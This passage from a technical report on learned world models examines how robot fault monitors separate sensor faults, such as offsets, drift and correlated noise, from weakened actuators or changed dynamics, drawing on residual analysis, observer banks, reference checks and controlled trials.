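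Li and colleagues did not test sensor faults as rival explanations. A noisier sensor could cause false alarms, because the Rao statistic relies on a stored estimate of normal noise. If the variance of the residuals doubled in every direction, the statistic would double too, and a test with four kinds of fault and a threshold set for 5% false alarms would then have a false alarm rate of about 31%. A camera that has twisted on its mount might also resemble a rotation of the commands, although the twisted image could reveal the problem.

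### LaplaceDiag: estimating each actuator's effect again

*LaplaceDiag* (Niggemann, 2026) estimates each actuator's effect directly instead of relying on a fixed list of transformations. Its neural network's prediction has two parts. One is a forecast from past readings, and the other is a matrix that converts new commands into changes in the readings. After training on healthy data, LaplaceDiag keeps the forecasting part fixed, subtracts the forecast from each new set of readings, and re-estimates the matrix by linear regression. An actuator becomes a suspect if its matrix entries have changed by more than they do in healthy recordings.

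Niggemann tested this on a simulated plant with two pumps and three tank-level sensors. In 120 recordings, one pump lost 40% or 60% of its effectiveness. Twenty minutes after the loss, LaplaceDiag named only the faulty pump in 113 of them. A different neural network predicted the healthy plant's tank levels more accurately, but a diagnosis based on it named only the faulty pump in 57.

The test also included 60 recordings with an offset in one of the sensors. LaplaceDiag raised an alarm in two of these, about the same rate as in healthy recordings, and identified neither pump as faulty at the final check. A monitor based on a linear predictor raised an alarm in all 60. This is fairly direct evidence that the relation between commands and readings can separate a sensor fault from a weak actuator. But it covers only sensor offsets, and this version of the method subtracts the average of each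 window, which probably removes much of an offset. A leak downstream of the pumps caused alarms in seven of 30 recordings, although both pumps were working.

The method needs commands that vary independently. If both pumps always speed up together, no regression can separate their effects, and LaplaceDiag reports that it can't determine the answer. Niggemann also warns that feedback from the sensors to the controller can bias the estimates.

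The single-channel example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose A = 0.9, both noise variances are 1, and the controller pushes the state back by half of each reading. A reading that is too high then causes a negative command and, one step later, a negative residual. Regressing the residuals on the commands gives a slope of +0.72, although the motor is healthy. If the sensor's noise variance doubles, the slope rises to +0.95, as if the motor had become stronger. Calibration on healthy data removes only the original bias, so the increase remains.

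Niggemann also tested LaplaceDiag on longer recordings from a simulated chemical plant under feedback control. It identified the expected valve in 497 of 498 evaluations (83 runs of each of two faults, each evaluated with three trained models). For one fault, however, the valve was only compensating for a loss of feed pressure, so the diagnosis pointed to the affected feed line rather than the original cause.

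### AWARE: estimating physical parameters

A monitor can also estimate the physical parameters behind the dynamics, such as motor strength, and check whether they have changed. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* combines this check with the scaled prediction error described earlier.

The team trained the world model in a simulation of a crane with random values for seven parameters: the top speed and inertia of each of the three motors, and the mass of the payload. One network converts the true parameters into a code, which the world model uses to predict the next state. Because the true parameters are usually unknown on a real crane, a second network learns to estimate this code from the last 64 states and actions, about three seconds of data.

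On the real crane, AWARE computes two scores. One measures how far the estimated code has moved from its values in normal runs. The other is the prediction error of the world model, which always receives the normal code. If it received the current estimate instead, the model could adapt to a weak motor and correctly predict the slower movement, which would hide the fault. In a test with accurate motion tracking, this change lowered one version's average precision from 0.90 to 0.81. (Average precision summarises how many alarms are correct across all thresholds, and 1 is perfect.)

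The table shows the average precision of AWARE's best version over the 240 crane runs.

| Evidence | Accurate motion tracking | Noisy camera estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Estimated dynamics only | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Noise affects prediction error more than it affects the estimated code, probably because every error includes the noise in the latest reading, whereas the code uses 64 steps. On the camera data, the average precision of three other methods that used only prediction error fell by 44% on average. The best competing method scored 0.61 on that data.

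The two kinds of evidence were also better at detecting different faults. The estimated code worked best when a motor had slowed to 50% or 75% of its normal speed, which was within the range of the training simulations. Prediction error was better at detecting collisions and motors that had slowed further or stopped.

With the camera data, AWARE identified the right motor in 88% of cases. Its estimates of motor strength were off by an average of 18 percentage points, so it was better at finding the faulty motor than at measuring the damage. The estimates took about 80 steps, or four seconds, to settle.

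The crane runs excluded perception failures, so they don't show whether AWARE can distinguish a weak motor from a failing sensor. The camera noise didn't test this either, because it was already present in the normal runs used as a reference. The training simulations did include sensor spikes, repeated readings and zero offsets, so AWARE may have learned to discount some sensor faults.

### Why one sensor is not enough

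Some sensor faults have exactly the same relation to the commands as a weak motor. Suppose the state follows s(t+1) = A s(t) + a(t), and the sensor starts to report half the true value. From then on, the readings follow

y(t+1) = A y(t) + 0.5 a(t)

A healthy sensor on a motor with half its normal gain would give the same equation, so regressing the residuals on the commands gives −0.5 in both cases.

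A second sensor can separate observation noise from changed dynamics. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) puts an actuator fault in the state equation, where it can affect every sensor that measures the resulting motion, and a sensor fault only in the equation for the reading. Changed dynamics should therefore disturb readings that depend on the same motion together, while a faulty sensor should disturb only its own reading.

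For example, imagine a robot joint that swings horizontally, so gravity doesn't affect its motion. An encoder measures its angle and a gyroscope measures its speed. A monitor can make three checks:

- **Encoder and gyroscope:** does the change in angle match the measured speed?
- **Gyroscope and command:** does the speed change as the command predicts?
- **Encoder and command:** does the angle change as the command and earlier angles predict?

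| Check that fails | Encoder reads half the angle | Gyroscope reads half the speed | Motor has half its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and gyroscope | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gyroscope and command | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encoder and command | Yes | No | Yes |

Each fault leaves a different check unaffected, so the monitor can tell a weak motor from an encoder that reads half the true angle.

The checks in the table use changes in angle, so a constant encoder offset would fail them only when it first appeared. A heavier load would give the same pattern as a weak motor, since both reduce the acceleration from each command. Comparing the channels separates sensor faults from changed physics here, but it doesn't show which physical part has changed.

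### Structured residuals and banks of observers

Control engineers call such checks structured residuals. An observer is a filtering predictor that estimates a system's state from its readings. According to *Improved sensor fault detection isolation and mitigation using multiple observers approach* (2017), one observer can detect a sensor fault, but identifying the faulty sensor usually takes a bank of observers. Kobayashi and Simon applied this approach to the sensors of aircraft engines in flight in *Evaluation of an Enhanced Bank of Kalman Filters* (2004).

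*A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) describes the arrangement in the table. Each filter is insensitive to one fault and sensitive to all the others, so the filter that doesn't respond identifies the fault. The paper's method can't handle simultaneous actuator and sensor faults. The joint example has the same weakness, because any two simultaneous faults can make all three checks fail, and that result doesn't show which two occurred.

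The number of sensors limits which faults a bank of filters can separate. Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, gives a rule for linear systems. If each filter must ignore at most k faults and there are m unknown disturbances, a suitable bank usually exists when the number of sensors exceeds k + m. Each check on the joint ignores one fault, so two sensors are enough. An unknown disturbance, such as wind, would raise the requirement to three. Separating all three faults when they can occur together also takes at least three sensors, even without wind.

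Extra checks can help when a fault is too weak to trigger every alarm it should. Without the first check, a weak motor that triggered only the gyroscope alarm would look like a faulty gyroscope. In a similar example with one input fault and two output faults, *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020) adds a third residual because the original two could not rule out the input fault.

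### When one bad sensor disturbs several channels

A direct predictor can spread one sensor's fault to other channels, as the earlier pendulum example showed. The first bad reading initially affects only the prediction error in its own channel. One step later, it also affects the error in every channel whose prediction depends on that reading.

A lasting offset can make the wrong sensor look faulty. In the pendulum example, an angle reading 0.1 radians too high changed the next residuals by −0.096 for the angle and +0.029 for the angular velocity. If the offset stays, the next angle reading is also 0.1 too high, so the angle residual is only +0.004, while the velocity residual is still +0.029. If both channels have similar noise, a monitor that looks for the largest residual would flag the velocity sensor.

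A sensor fault stays in its own channel only if no other prediction uses that reading. For example, a walking robot's joint movements on a flat floor don't depend on where it is in the room, so an error in its position reading need not affect the joint predictions. Filtering predictors can also spread a fault to other channels, because one false reading may change their estimate of the whole state.

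Changed physics may disturb mainly one channel. If a weak motor lowers a joint's speed by 0.1 radians per second over a step of 0.02 seconds, it lowers the angle by only 0.001 radians. The angle error may be too small to notice until several steps have passed. The model car with socks on its wheels also had its clearest error in one channel. Counting the disturbed channels after one step can therefore misidentify either kind of fault.

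A bank of predictors keeps a sensor fault from spreading to other sensors' prediction errors by leaving the suspect sensor out of the inputs. For example, a predictor that doesn't use an encoder's reading can still predict that reading, so a faulty encoder affects only the comparison between its predicted and actual readings. The world model of Zollicoffer and colleagues could provide such predictions, because they trained it with random sensors blanked out. But the monitor would need to convert the predictions back into sensor readings, because a fault in one sensor can affect many entries of a latent code, and so can a change in the physics.

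### How different the patterns need to be

Two faults can have different patterns and still be hard to separate. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (Taheri, Han and colleagues, 2026) represents each fault as a direction, given by its effects on the readings and their rates of change. The paper uses the smallest angle between this direction and any combination of the other possible faults' directions. If the angle is zero, no linear check of those readings at that moment can isolate the fault. The angle can change as the system moves, so a fault may be identifiable only at some moments.

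A fault takes longer to isolate when its effect lies at a small angle to the effects that other faults could produce together. At about 6 degrees, only a tenth of the effect is distinctive, so isolating the fault takes roughly 100 times as many readings as at 90 degrees. Spare actuators can reduce the angle to zero. A spacecraft rotates about only three independent axes, so if it has four reaction wheels, any three can together reproduce the fourth's effect on the rotation. Identifying the faulty wheel then requires another reading, such as wheel speed, or an assumption that few wheels fail at once.

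In Taheri and colleagues' simulation of such a spacecraft, two wheels lost 75% and 50% of their effectiveness while the roll and pitch sensors had oscillating errors. Their neural observer tracked both sensor errors and kept its error estimate for the healthy yaw sensor near zero. The observer's networks had already learned from examples of faults, and it adjusted only their last layers during the test.

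*Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching* (Ibrahim, Taheri and colleagues, 2026) compares actuator and sensor faults using a learned model of the dynamics. The network predicts a spacecraft's next state from its recent states and an assumed condition for each wheel and sensor. The diagnosis is the set of conditions that makes the recorded flight most probable. In tests on ten noisy flights for each of ten fault combinations, the method chose the right combination 67% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. An extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear systems, scored 70%.

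Ibrahim and colleagues prefer their method because its false-alarm rate was 3.67%, against 31% for the filter, but the two rates may not be comparable. Each of the 100 flights has ten possible answers, nine of them wrong, which makes 900 possible wrong answers in total. The method's 33 mistakes are 3.67% of these. By the same calculation, the filter's 30 mistakes would give 3.3%.

The 67% figure also doesn't measure how often the method mistook a sensor fault for an actuator fault, because the combinations could include both kinds of fault. The faulty angle sensors also fed the controller, so they changed how the spacecraft moved. A faulty sensor outside the control loop would not affect the motion.

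## Cases the residual cannot settle, and what can

In the earlier single-channel example, a sensor offset of 10 and a new constant force of 1 ended up producing identical residuals. A better test would not have separated them, because the two causes produce the same readings. Other pairs of causes have the same problem, and an agent can tell them apart only with evidence from outside the residual.

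### A sensor offset can pass for a force

Suppose the state follows

s(t+1) = A s(t) + u(t)

where u(t) is the command, and the sensor always reads b too high. The true state is then y(t) − b. Substituting this into the equation gives

y(t+1) = A y(t) + u(t) + (1 − A) b

A sensor with a constant offset b gives the same equation as a healthy sensor when a constant force of (1 − A) b acts on the state. With A = 0.9, an offset of 10 looks like a force of 1. Random disturbances and ordinary sensor noise add the same terms in both cases, so they don't help tell the two apart.

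The true states differ by 10. If a controller holds the reading at 0, the robot is at 0 under the force but at −10 under the offset. As long as nothing else reveals the true state, every sequence of readings and commands has the same probability under both explanations. No monitor that uses only this record can do better than guess, whatever its predictor and however long it runs.

Mixtures are just as ambiguous. Any offset b between 0 and 10 gives the same readings when combined with a force of 1 − 0.1b, for example an offset of 4 with a force of 0.6. A monitor that estimates the offset as 5 could therefore be wrong by 5 in either direction, and no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error.

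Test commands can't distinguish a sensor offset from a constant force if they simply add to the state, because u(t) enters both equations in the same way. An action that changes A can. Suppose stiffening an adjustable spring in a joint lowers A to 0.5. If the sensor has an offset of 10, a predictor that knows the new A will have a residual of (1 − 0.5) × 10 = 5. If a constant force is acting instead, the residual will still be 1. The residuals differ because the spring's pull depends on the joint's true distance from its rest position, not the distance the sensor reports.

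The onset can help distinguish an offset from a constant force if the offset appears suddenly. The direct predictor's residuals are then +10, +1, +1, while a constant force gives +1 from the start. An offset that grows by 0.01 per step has no such jump. Its residual starts at 0.01 and rises by 0.001 per step, exactly as it would under a small, slowly growing force. With a noise variance of 1, neither the offset nor the force would be visible at first.

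When A = 1, the force (1 − A) b is zero, so a settled offset leaves no residual. This applies to any quantity whose value doesn't affect how it changes, such as a robot's position on a flat floor. If the robot's position sensor reads two metres too far east, the world model still predicts each movement correctly and every reading accurately, but the robot may drive into a wall.

The ambiguity isn't limited to offsets or linear systems. Suppose a sensor reports h(s) instead of s, where h is any reversible function. Without noise, the readings follow

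y(t+1) = h( f( h⁻¹(y(t)), a(t) ) )

A healthy sensor would give the same readings in an environment whose dynamics followed this rule. The sensor that reports half the true value, which looked like a weak motor in the previous section, is the case h(s) = s/2. Choosing between the explanations requires assuming that some changes in the dynamics are implausible. For example, an angle offset on a pendulum acts like an extra torque that is strongest near the bottom of the swing and nearly zero when the pendulum is horizontal. A wide enough swing would rule out a constant torque, but not a torque that happens to vary in this way.

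### How fast a sensor must drift before the errors reveal it

A slow offset can be hard to detect as well as to explain. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Zhe Hong measured how fast a sensor has to drift before the drift can be detected from a world model's errors.

The experiments used four robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo: the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. Each had a trained policy and a direct predictor that computed the next reading from the current reading and action. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an error to the velocity readings that grew by ε per step, reaching 700ε by the end of the episode. The values of ε ranged from 0.0001 to 0.5.

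Three families of detectors monitored the squared prediction error:

- The Doubt Index smooths the error over time and raises an alarm when it stays several standard deviations above its baseline for a set number of steps.
- The variance detector checks whether the error has become more variable over the last 50 steps.
- The percentile detector compares unsmoothed errors over five steps with the 95th or 99th percentile of the baseline errors.

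Each combination of robot, detector setting and drift rate had 80 episodes. For every detector, the detection rate rose sharply from about 0% to about 100% as ε increased. The table gives the range of thresholds for different settings of the Doubt Index.

| Robot | Normal squared error | Threshold for ε | Falls before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | No |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | Yes |
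| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | Sometimes |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | No |

A more accurate world model did not necessarily detect slower drift. Hopper had the smallest normal error and the highest threshold. Resizing the network changed the normal error but hardly affected the thresholds, because the Doubt Index measures errors relative to their normal variation. For a single robot, the detector's settings predicted the threshold fairly well, but one formula for all four fitted poorly. Hong concludes that the missing factor is how strongly the prediction error responds to drift in each environment.

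The single-channel model suggests why this response varies so much. A drift of ε per step gives a direct predictor a residual of

ε × [1 + (1 − A) t]

after t steps. With A = 1, this stays at ε however large the offset becomes. With A = 0.9, it grows to about 71ε by the end of the episode. Two robots with equally accurate world models can therefore have very different thresholds.

Walker2d was the hardest robot to monitor reliably. Even when there was almost no drift, the detectors raised false alarms in 12–44% of its episodes. The experiments did not test whether a detector could identify the cause of an alarm. Hong acknowledges this limitation.

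### When the robot falls before the alarm

Hopper often fell before any detector raised an alarm. At ε = 0.05, it fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector responded in time. Hong estimates that the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper fell in about half of the episodes even with almost no drift, but drift made it fall more often and sooner.

Hong concludes that no internal monitor could catch such failures. The experiments don't establish this, because all three detectors discard the sign of the error. A rough calculation for this report suggests that a test that keeps the sign could be fast enough. Hopper's normal squared error of about 0.0024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.05, so a drift of 0.05 per step shifts the residual by at least one standard deviation. The CUSUM described earlier, with a threshold of 8, detects such a shift in about 16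 steps on average.

That calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the drifting combination of channels is known in advance. A test that had to search several combinations would take longer. An alarm nine steps before a fall may also be too late for the robot to recover.

### Does oscillating drift leave no trace?

Hong also tested an error that followed a sine wave with a period of 100 steps and a peak of ε. No detector found it on any robot, even at ε = 0.5. The proposed explanation is that positive and negative errors cancel over each cycle, so the prediction error contains no information about the drift.

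The rest of this subsection is this report's own analysis of that claim. Squared errors are never negative, so they can't cancel. A simpler explanation is that the sine waves were too small and too slow to affect a direct predictor much.

For the same ε, the linear drift reaches 700ε by the end of an episode, while the sine drift never exceeds ε. The largest sine drift tested peaks at 0.5, about the error that a linear drift of 0.0007 per step reaches by then. That rate is below Hopper's threshold and near the low end of the ranges for HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

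The sine also changes by at most 0.063ε from one reading to the next, so most of the error cancels in a direct predictor's residual, as it does with a settled offset.

| Drift | Largest error in the reading | Largest residual, A = 1 | Largest residual, A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 700ε | ε | 71ε |
| Sine | ε | 0.063ε | 0.12ε |

For HalfCheetah with A = 1, the largest sine adds an average of about 0.0005 to a normal squared error of 0.163. This 0.3% increase is far too small to trigger detectors that require a change of several standard deviations.

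Hong offers a frequency analysis as further evidence. At ε = 0.01, linear drift raised the power of HalfCheetah's prediction error to about 200 times normal, while the sine left it at 0.8 times normal. But a sine of this size would add only 0.00005 to the squared error even if the predictor removed none of it. That is too small to see, so the comparison can't show that the residual contains no information.

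A test that keeps the residuals' signs could look for the sine by multiplying the residuals by a wave of the same period and summing the products. If HalfCheetah's reported normal squared error is the total for its 17 channels and is spread evenly among them, the expected score after 700 steps is about 36 for ε = 0.5 and A = 1. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 6 if the period is known, and about 18 if the test searches 350 possible periods. If the reported error is the average per channel, the expected score from one episode is only about 2, and the test would need about nine episodes to reach 18.

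These figures assume that normal errors are independent over time, which is unlikely for a running robot. Even so, the evidence grows with more data, so the drift does affect the prediction errors. One detail of the original result is also unexplained. Detectors that raise false alarms in 12–44% of Walker2d's nearly drift-free episodes should have fired in some of its sine episodes by chance, yet the reported detection rate was indistinguishable from zero.

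Finding the sine would still not identify its cause, because with A = 0.9, a real force that oscillates with an amplitude of 0.12ε and the right timing would produce the same readings.

### Sensor noise that persists

Sensor noise can also be correlated from one reading to the next. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) give the example of a smudge on a robot's camera, which causes a series of systematic errors rather than independent random ones. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, they tested whether detectors notice when noise becomes correlated over time. They trained simulated agents with uncorrelated noise, then made the noise correlated over one or two steps from a random point in the episode, keeping its magnitude the same.

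One of the detectors, PEDM, uses an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state and scores the prediction error. It performed little better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.59 for correlated sensor noise and 0.57 for correlated noise in the state. The main exception was one-step sensor noise on the simulated robot arm Reacher, where PEDM averaged 0.84.

Nasvytis and colleagues then built DEXTER, which summarises the last ten readings in each channel with statistics such as their autocorrelation and number of peaks. An algorithm trained on normal data scores how unusual these statistics are. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 settings with sensor noise and 11 of 12 with state noise. On the two simplest tasks, DEXTER with a CUSUM took an average of 8 to 43 steps to detect correlated sensor noise, compared with 79 to 199 for PEDM with a CUSUM. So the readings contained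 evidence that was mostly absent from the one-step errors. But DEXTER gives the same kind of alarm for sensor noise and state noise, so the alarm doesn't identify the source.

Correlated noise also undermines the sign test from earlier. Let φ be the correlation between neighbouring sensor errors. The part of a direct predictor's residual that comes from these errors then has

variance = (1 + A² − 2Aφ) R

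covariance of neighbours = (φ − A)(1 − Aφ) R

The table shows the results for A = 0.9 and R = 1, with no other noise.

| Correlation of sensor errors (φ) | Residual variance | Lag-one correlation | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 | −0.50 | Ordinary sensor noise |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | −0.24 | Sensor noise mixed with random pushes |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0 | Random pushes |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | +0.35 | A slowly changing force |

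Successive residuals tend to have opposite signs when sensor errors fade faster than the state does, and the same sign when they fade more slowly. If both fade at the same rate, the residuals are exactly what random pushes to the state would produce. In general, false readings that fully fit the learned dynamics leave the residuals looking normal.

The residual variance also falls as the sensor errors become more correlated. With a monitor that flags only large errors, the smudged camera could therefore appear unusually good. This calculation may help explain PEDM's low scores, but it doesn't explain the exception on Reacher.

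### Evidence that can separate an offset from a force

The next table shows what each kind of extra evidence would reveal. It uses the earlier offset of 10 and force of 1, with A = 0.9 unless stated otherwise.

| Evidence | Sensor reads 10 too high | Constant force of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive test command | Residual of 1 | Residual of 1 |
| Stiffer spring (A = 0.5) | Residual of 5 | Residual of 1 |
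| Second sensor for the same quantity | Sensors disagree by 10 | Sensors agree |
| Known position, such as an end stop | Reading is 10 too high | Reading is correct |
| Reward expected from the current reading | Differs from the actual reward | Matches the actual reward |
| Normal recording from the same session | Residual has risen by 1 | Residual has risen by 1 |

### A second sensor

A second sensor can distinguish a false reading from a real movement if the same fault doesn't affect both sensors. If each sensor has a noise variance of 1, an average difference of 0.5 between them reaches two standard errors after 32 readings from each.

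The disagreement alone doesn't show which sensor is wrong. The dynamics can help when A is below 1. If the first sensor reads 10 too high, it has a residual of 1 and the second sensor has none. The same residuals would appear if the second sensor read 10 too low while a real force pushed the state up, but that requires two faults at once. When A = 1, neither sensor has a residual, so the agent needs a third sensor or a known reference.

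The second sensor also has to measure something the fault affects. A gyroscope can't reveal a settled offset in a joint encoder, but a camera that sees the arm's position could. The wrist camera that Li and colleagues used with ACTUS served this purpose, although it couldn't show whether the encoder's zero or the joint itself had moved.

Two cameras behind the same fogged window don't provide independent evidence. Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, that repeated measurements from one data-processing pipeline aren't independent evidence, however many there are.

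Zollicoffer and colleagues assume that an AI system can't distinguish noise from useful information in an observation. Their agent rejects sensors that conflict with its world model, but it would keep a sensor with a settled offset and A = 1 because that sensor causes no surprise. Comparing the sensors with each other would reveal the offset.

### A known physical reference

An agent can also check its sensor against a known value. For example, a robot can move a joint to an end stop at a known angle, or read its gyroscope while standing still. A small constant force does not move the joint at the end stop, so an error of 10 in the reading must come from the sensor.

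One reference point reveals an offset but not a scale error. If the end stop is at zero, a sensor that reports half the true angle will still read correctly there. A second stop at 90 degrees would expose the error, because the sensor would read 45. Two references can therefore distinguish the half-scale sensor from the motor with half its gain, which additive test commands can't do.

Raynal and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a model's error rate gradually rises after someone replaces a sensor. The errors are structured and persistent, which might suggest that the model no longer fits the world. Recalibration then shows that the new sensor has a systematic offset. Correcting the offset returns the error rate to its original level without any change to the model, so the model was not at fault. If the errors had stayed high after the correction, something else would also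 have been wrong.

They also argue that a diagnostic system should be allowed to return the verdict "non-determined". It should keep several explanations open until it finds an observation for which they predict different results. If every explanation predicts the same test result, the system should record the test as uninformative, not as support for the leading explanation. For example, an additive test command cannot distinguish an offset from a constant force, though it is useful for other faults.

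### Reward from an independent source

Reward can act as another sensor if the agent doesn't compute it from the suspect reading. Suppose the reward is minus the robot's true distance from 0, measured by an outside camera, and the controller holds the reading at 0. With a constant force, the robot is at 0 and receives a reward of 0, as expected from the reading. With a sensor offset of 10, the robot is at −10 and receives −10. If the agent calculates the reward from the faulty reading, it gets 0 in both cases and can't use the reward to tell them apart.

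Domberg and Schildbach monitor reward errors because the observation error alone doesn't show how a change affects the task. When they put socks on their model car's wheels, for example, reward dropped noticeably but the change was barely visible in the averaged residual. They monitor observations too because reward can be sparse or delayed.

A fall in reward can come from changed dynamics or from a faulty speed sensor that makes the car take corners too fast. To isolate a sensor fault, a monitor would have to compare the actual reward with the reward implied by the current reading, without forecasting ahead. This works only if the reward depends on the quantity that the sensor measures. Domberg and Schildbach average their reward error over 15 predicted steps, so a change in dynamics raises it too.

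### A normal recording from the same session

A recent recording of normal operation can separate a new fault from the world model's existing errors. In the ACTUS study, Li and colleagues found that part of the model error stays constant within a recording session, so it can look like a small actuator fault. They proved that a shift smaller than the normal variation between sessions can't be detected from one session's data, however many episodes it contains.

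Suppose the estimated rotation of a healthy arm varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. An estimate of 1 degree is then weak evidence for or against a fault, even after 1,000 episodes. But if the session began with normal episodes, the monitor can subtract their average estimate, which removes the session's constant error. If single-episode estimates vary with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the difference between the averages of 400 normal and 400 suspect episodes has a standard error of 0.35 degrees, so a real shift of 1 degree would be nearly three standard errors.

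The recording must also match the stage of the task. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested 15 detectors on six simulated tasks. When they split normal episodes into early and late parts, eight detectors appeared to find an anomaly in the late part because their scores drifted during the episode. They avoid this, as in their earlier benchmark, by comparing each score with that of a normal run at the same time step. A real robot can't repeat a run exactly, but it could perform the same short manoeuvre at the start of each shift and again after an alarm.

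This comparison removes old model errors, but it doesn't identify the source of a new one. It also misses any fault that was already present in the "normal" recording.

### What past episodes cannot attribute

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour may not show whether its world model caused a failure. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove this for agents that plan with a world model. They divide the loss, meaning the best possible return minus the actual return, into two parts:

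- **The planner's share** is what the agent would still lose if it planned with a perfect model.
- **The model's share** is the further loss from planning with the actual model. It can be negative, because a wrong model sometimes leads a poor planner to a better choice.

Passive data can't always determine these shares (their Theorem 1). The proof uses a task with three actions. The first always fails, the second succeeds with unknown probability, and the third always succeeds. Success earns, say, 10 points. The world model predicts that all three will fail. The planner considers only the first two actions and chooses the first if their predicted rewards are equal.

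The agent therefore always takes the first action and earns nothing. With a perfect model, it would take the second action whenever that action had any chance of success. The shares depend entirely on this chance:

| Chance that the second action succeeds | Planner's share of the loss | Model's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 |

In every row, the record shows the agent taking the first action and failing. The world model predicts this outcome correctly and is wrong only about actions the agent never tries, so its prediction error is zero even when it causes the whole loss. However many episodes the agent records, any estimate of the planner's share of the loss has a worst-case average error of at least 5 points.

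The theorem is about planners and world models, but the same reasoning applies to the offset and the force. If two explanations predict the same record, no analysis of that record can show which is correct.

### Controlled trials

The ambiguity in the three-action task disappears if the agent tries the second action often enough to learn its chance of success. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 400 pairs of simulated cases that shared a world model and a passive record but differed in the effect of one untried action. Targeted trials raised attribution accuracy from 50.25%, about the same as guessing, to 100%.

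Measuring the two shares in general is harder, because it requires running the policy the planner would have chosen with a perfect model. If returns lie between 0 and 10 and the best policy is known, running the actual, perfect-model and best policies for 1,000 episodes each is enough to estimate both shares to within about 1 point with 95% confidence. This is feasible in a simulator, but a deployed robot rarely has a perfect model to plan with.

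Controlled trials can also distinguish a noisy sensor from a weak motor. In the previous section, feedback from a noisy sensor made a healthy motor look stronger than it was, because sensor errors influenced both the commands and the residuals. Adding small random pulses to the commands avoids this, since sensor errors can't affect the choice of pulse. The average response to the pulses then falls if the motor weakens, but not if the sensor is noisy. With A = 0.9, both noise variances equal to 1 and pulses of +1 or −1, the drop caused by losing half the motor's gain reaches two standard errors after about 45 steps.

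In a simulator, an agent's developers can also replay the same episode with one event changed. Li and colleagues used such replays to find the two blackouts that made their *Pong* agent lose points. A physical robot can't return to exactly the same moment, so it has to repeat its trials and average the results. Each trial carries some risk if the motor is failing.
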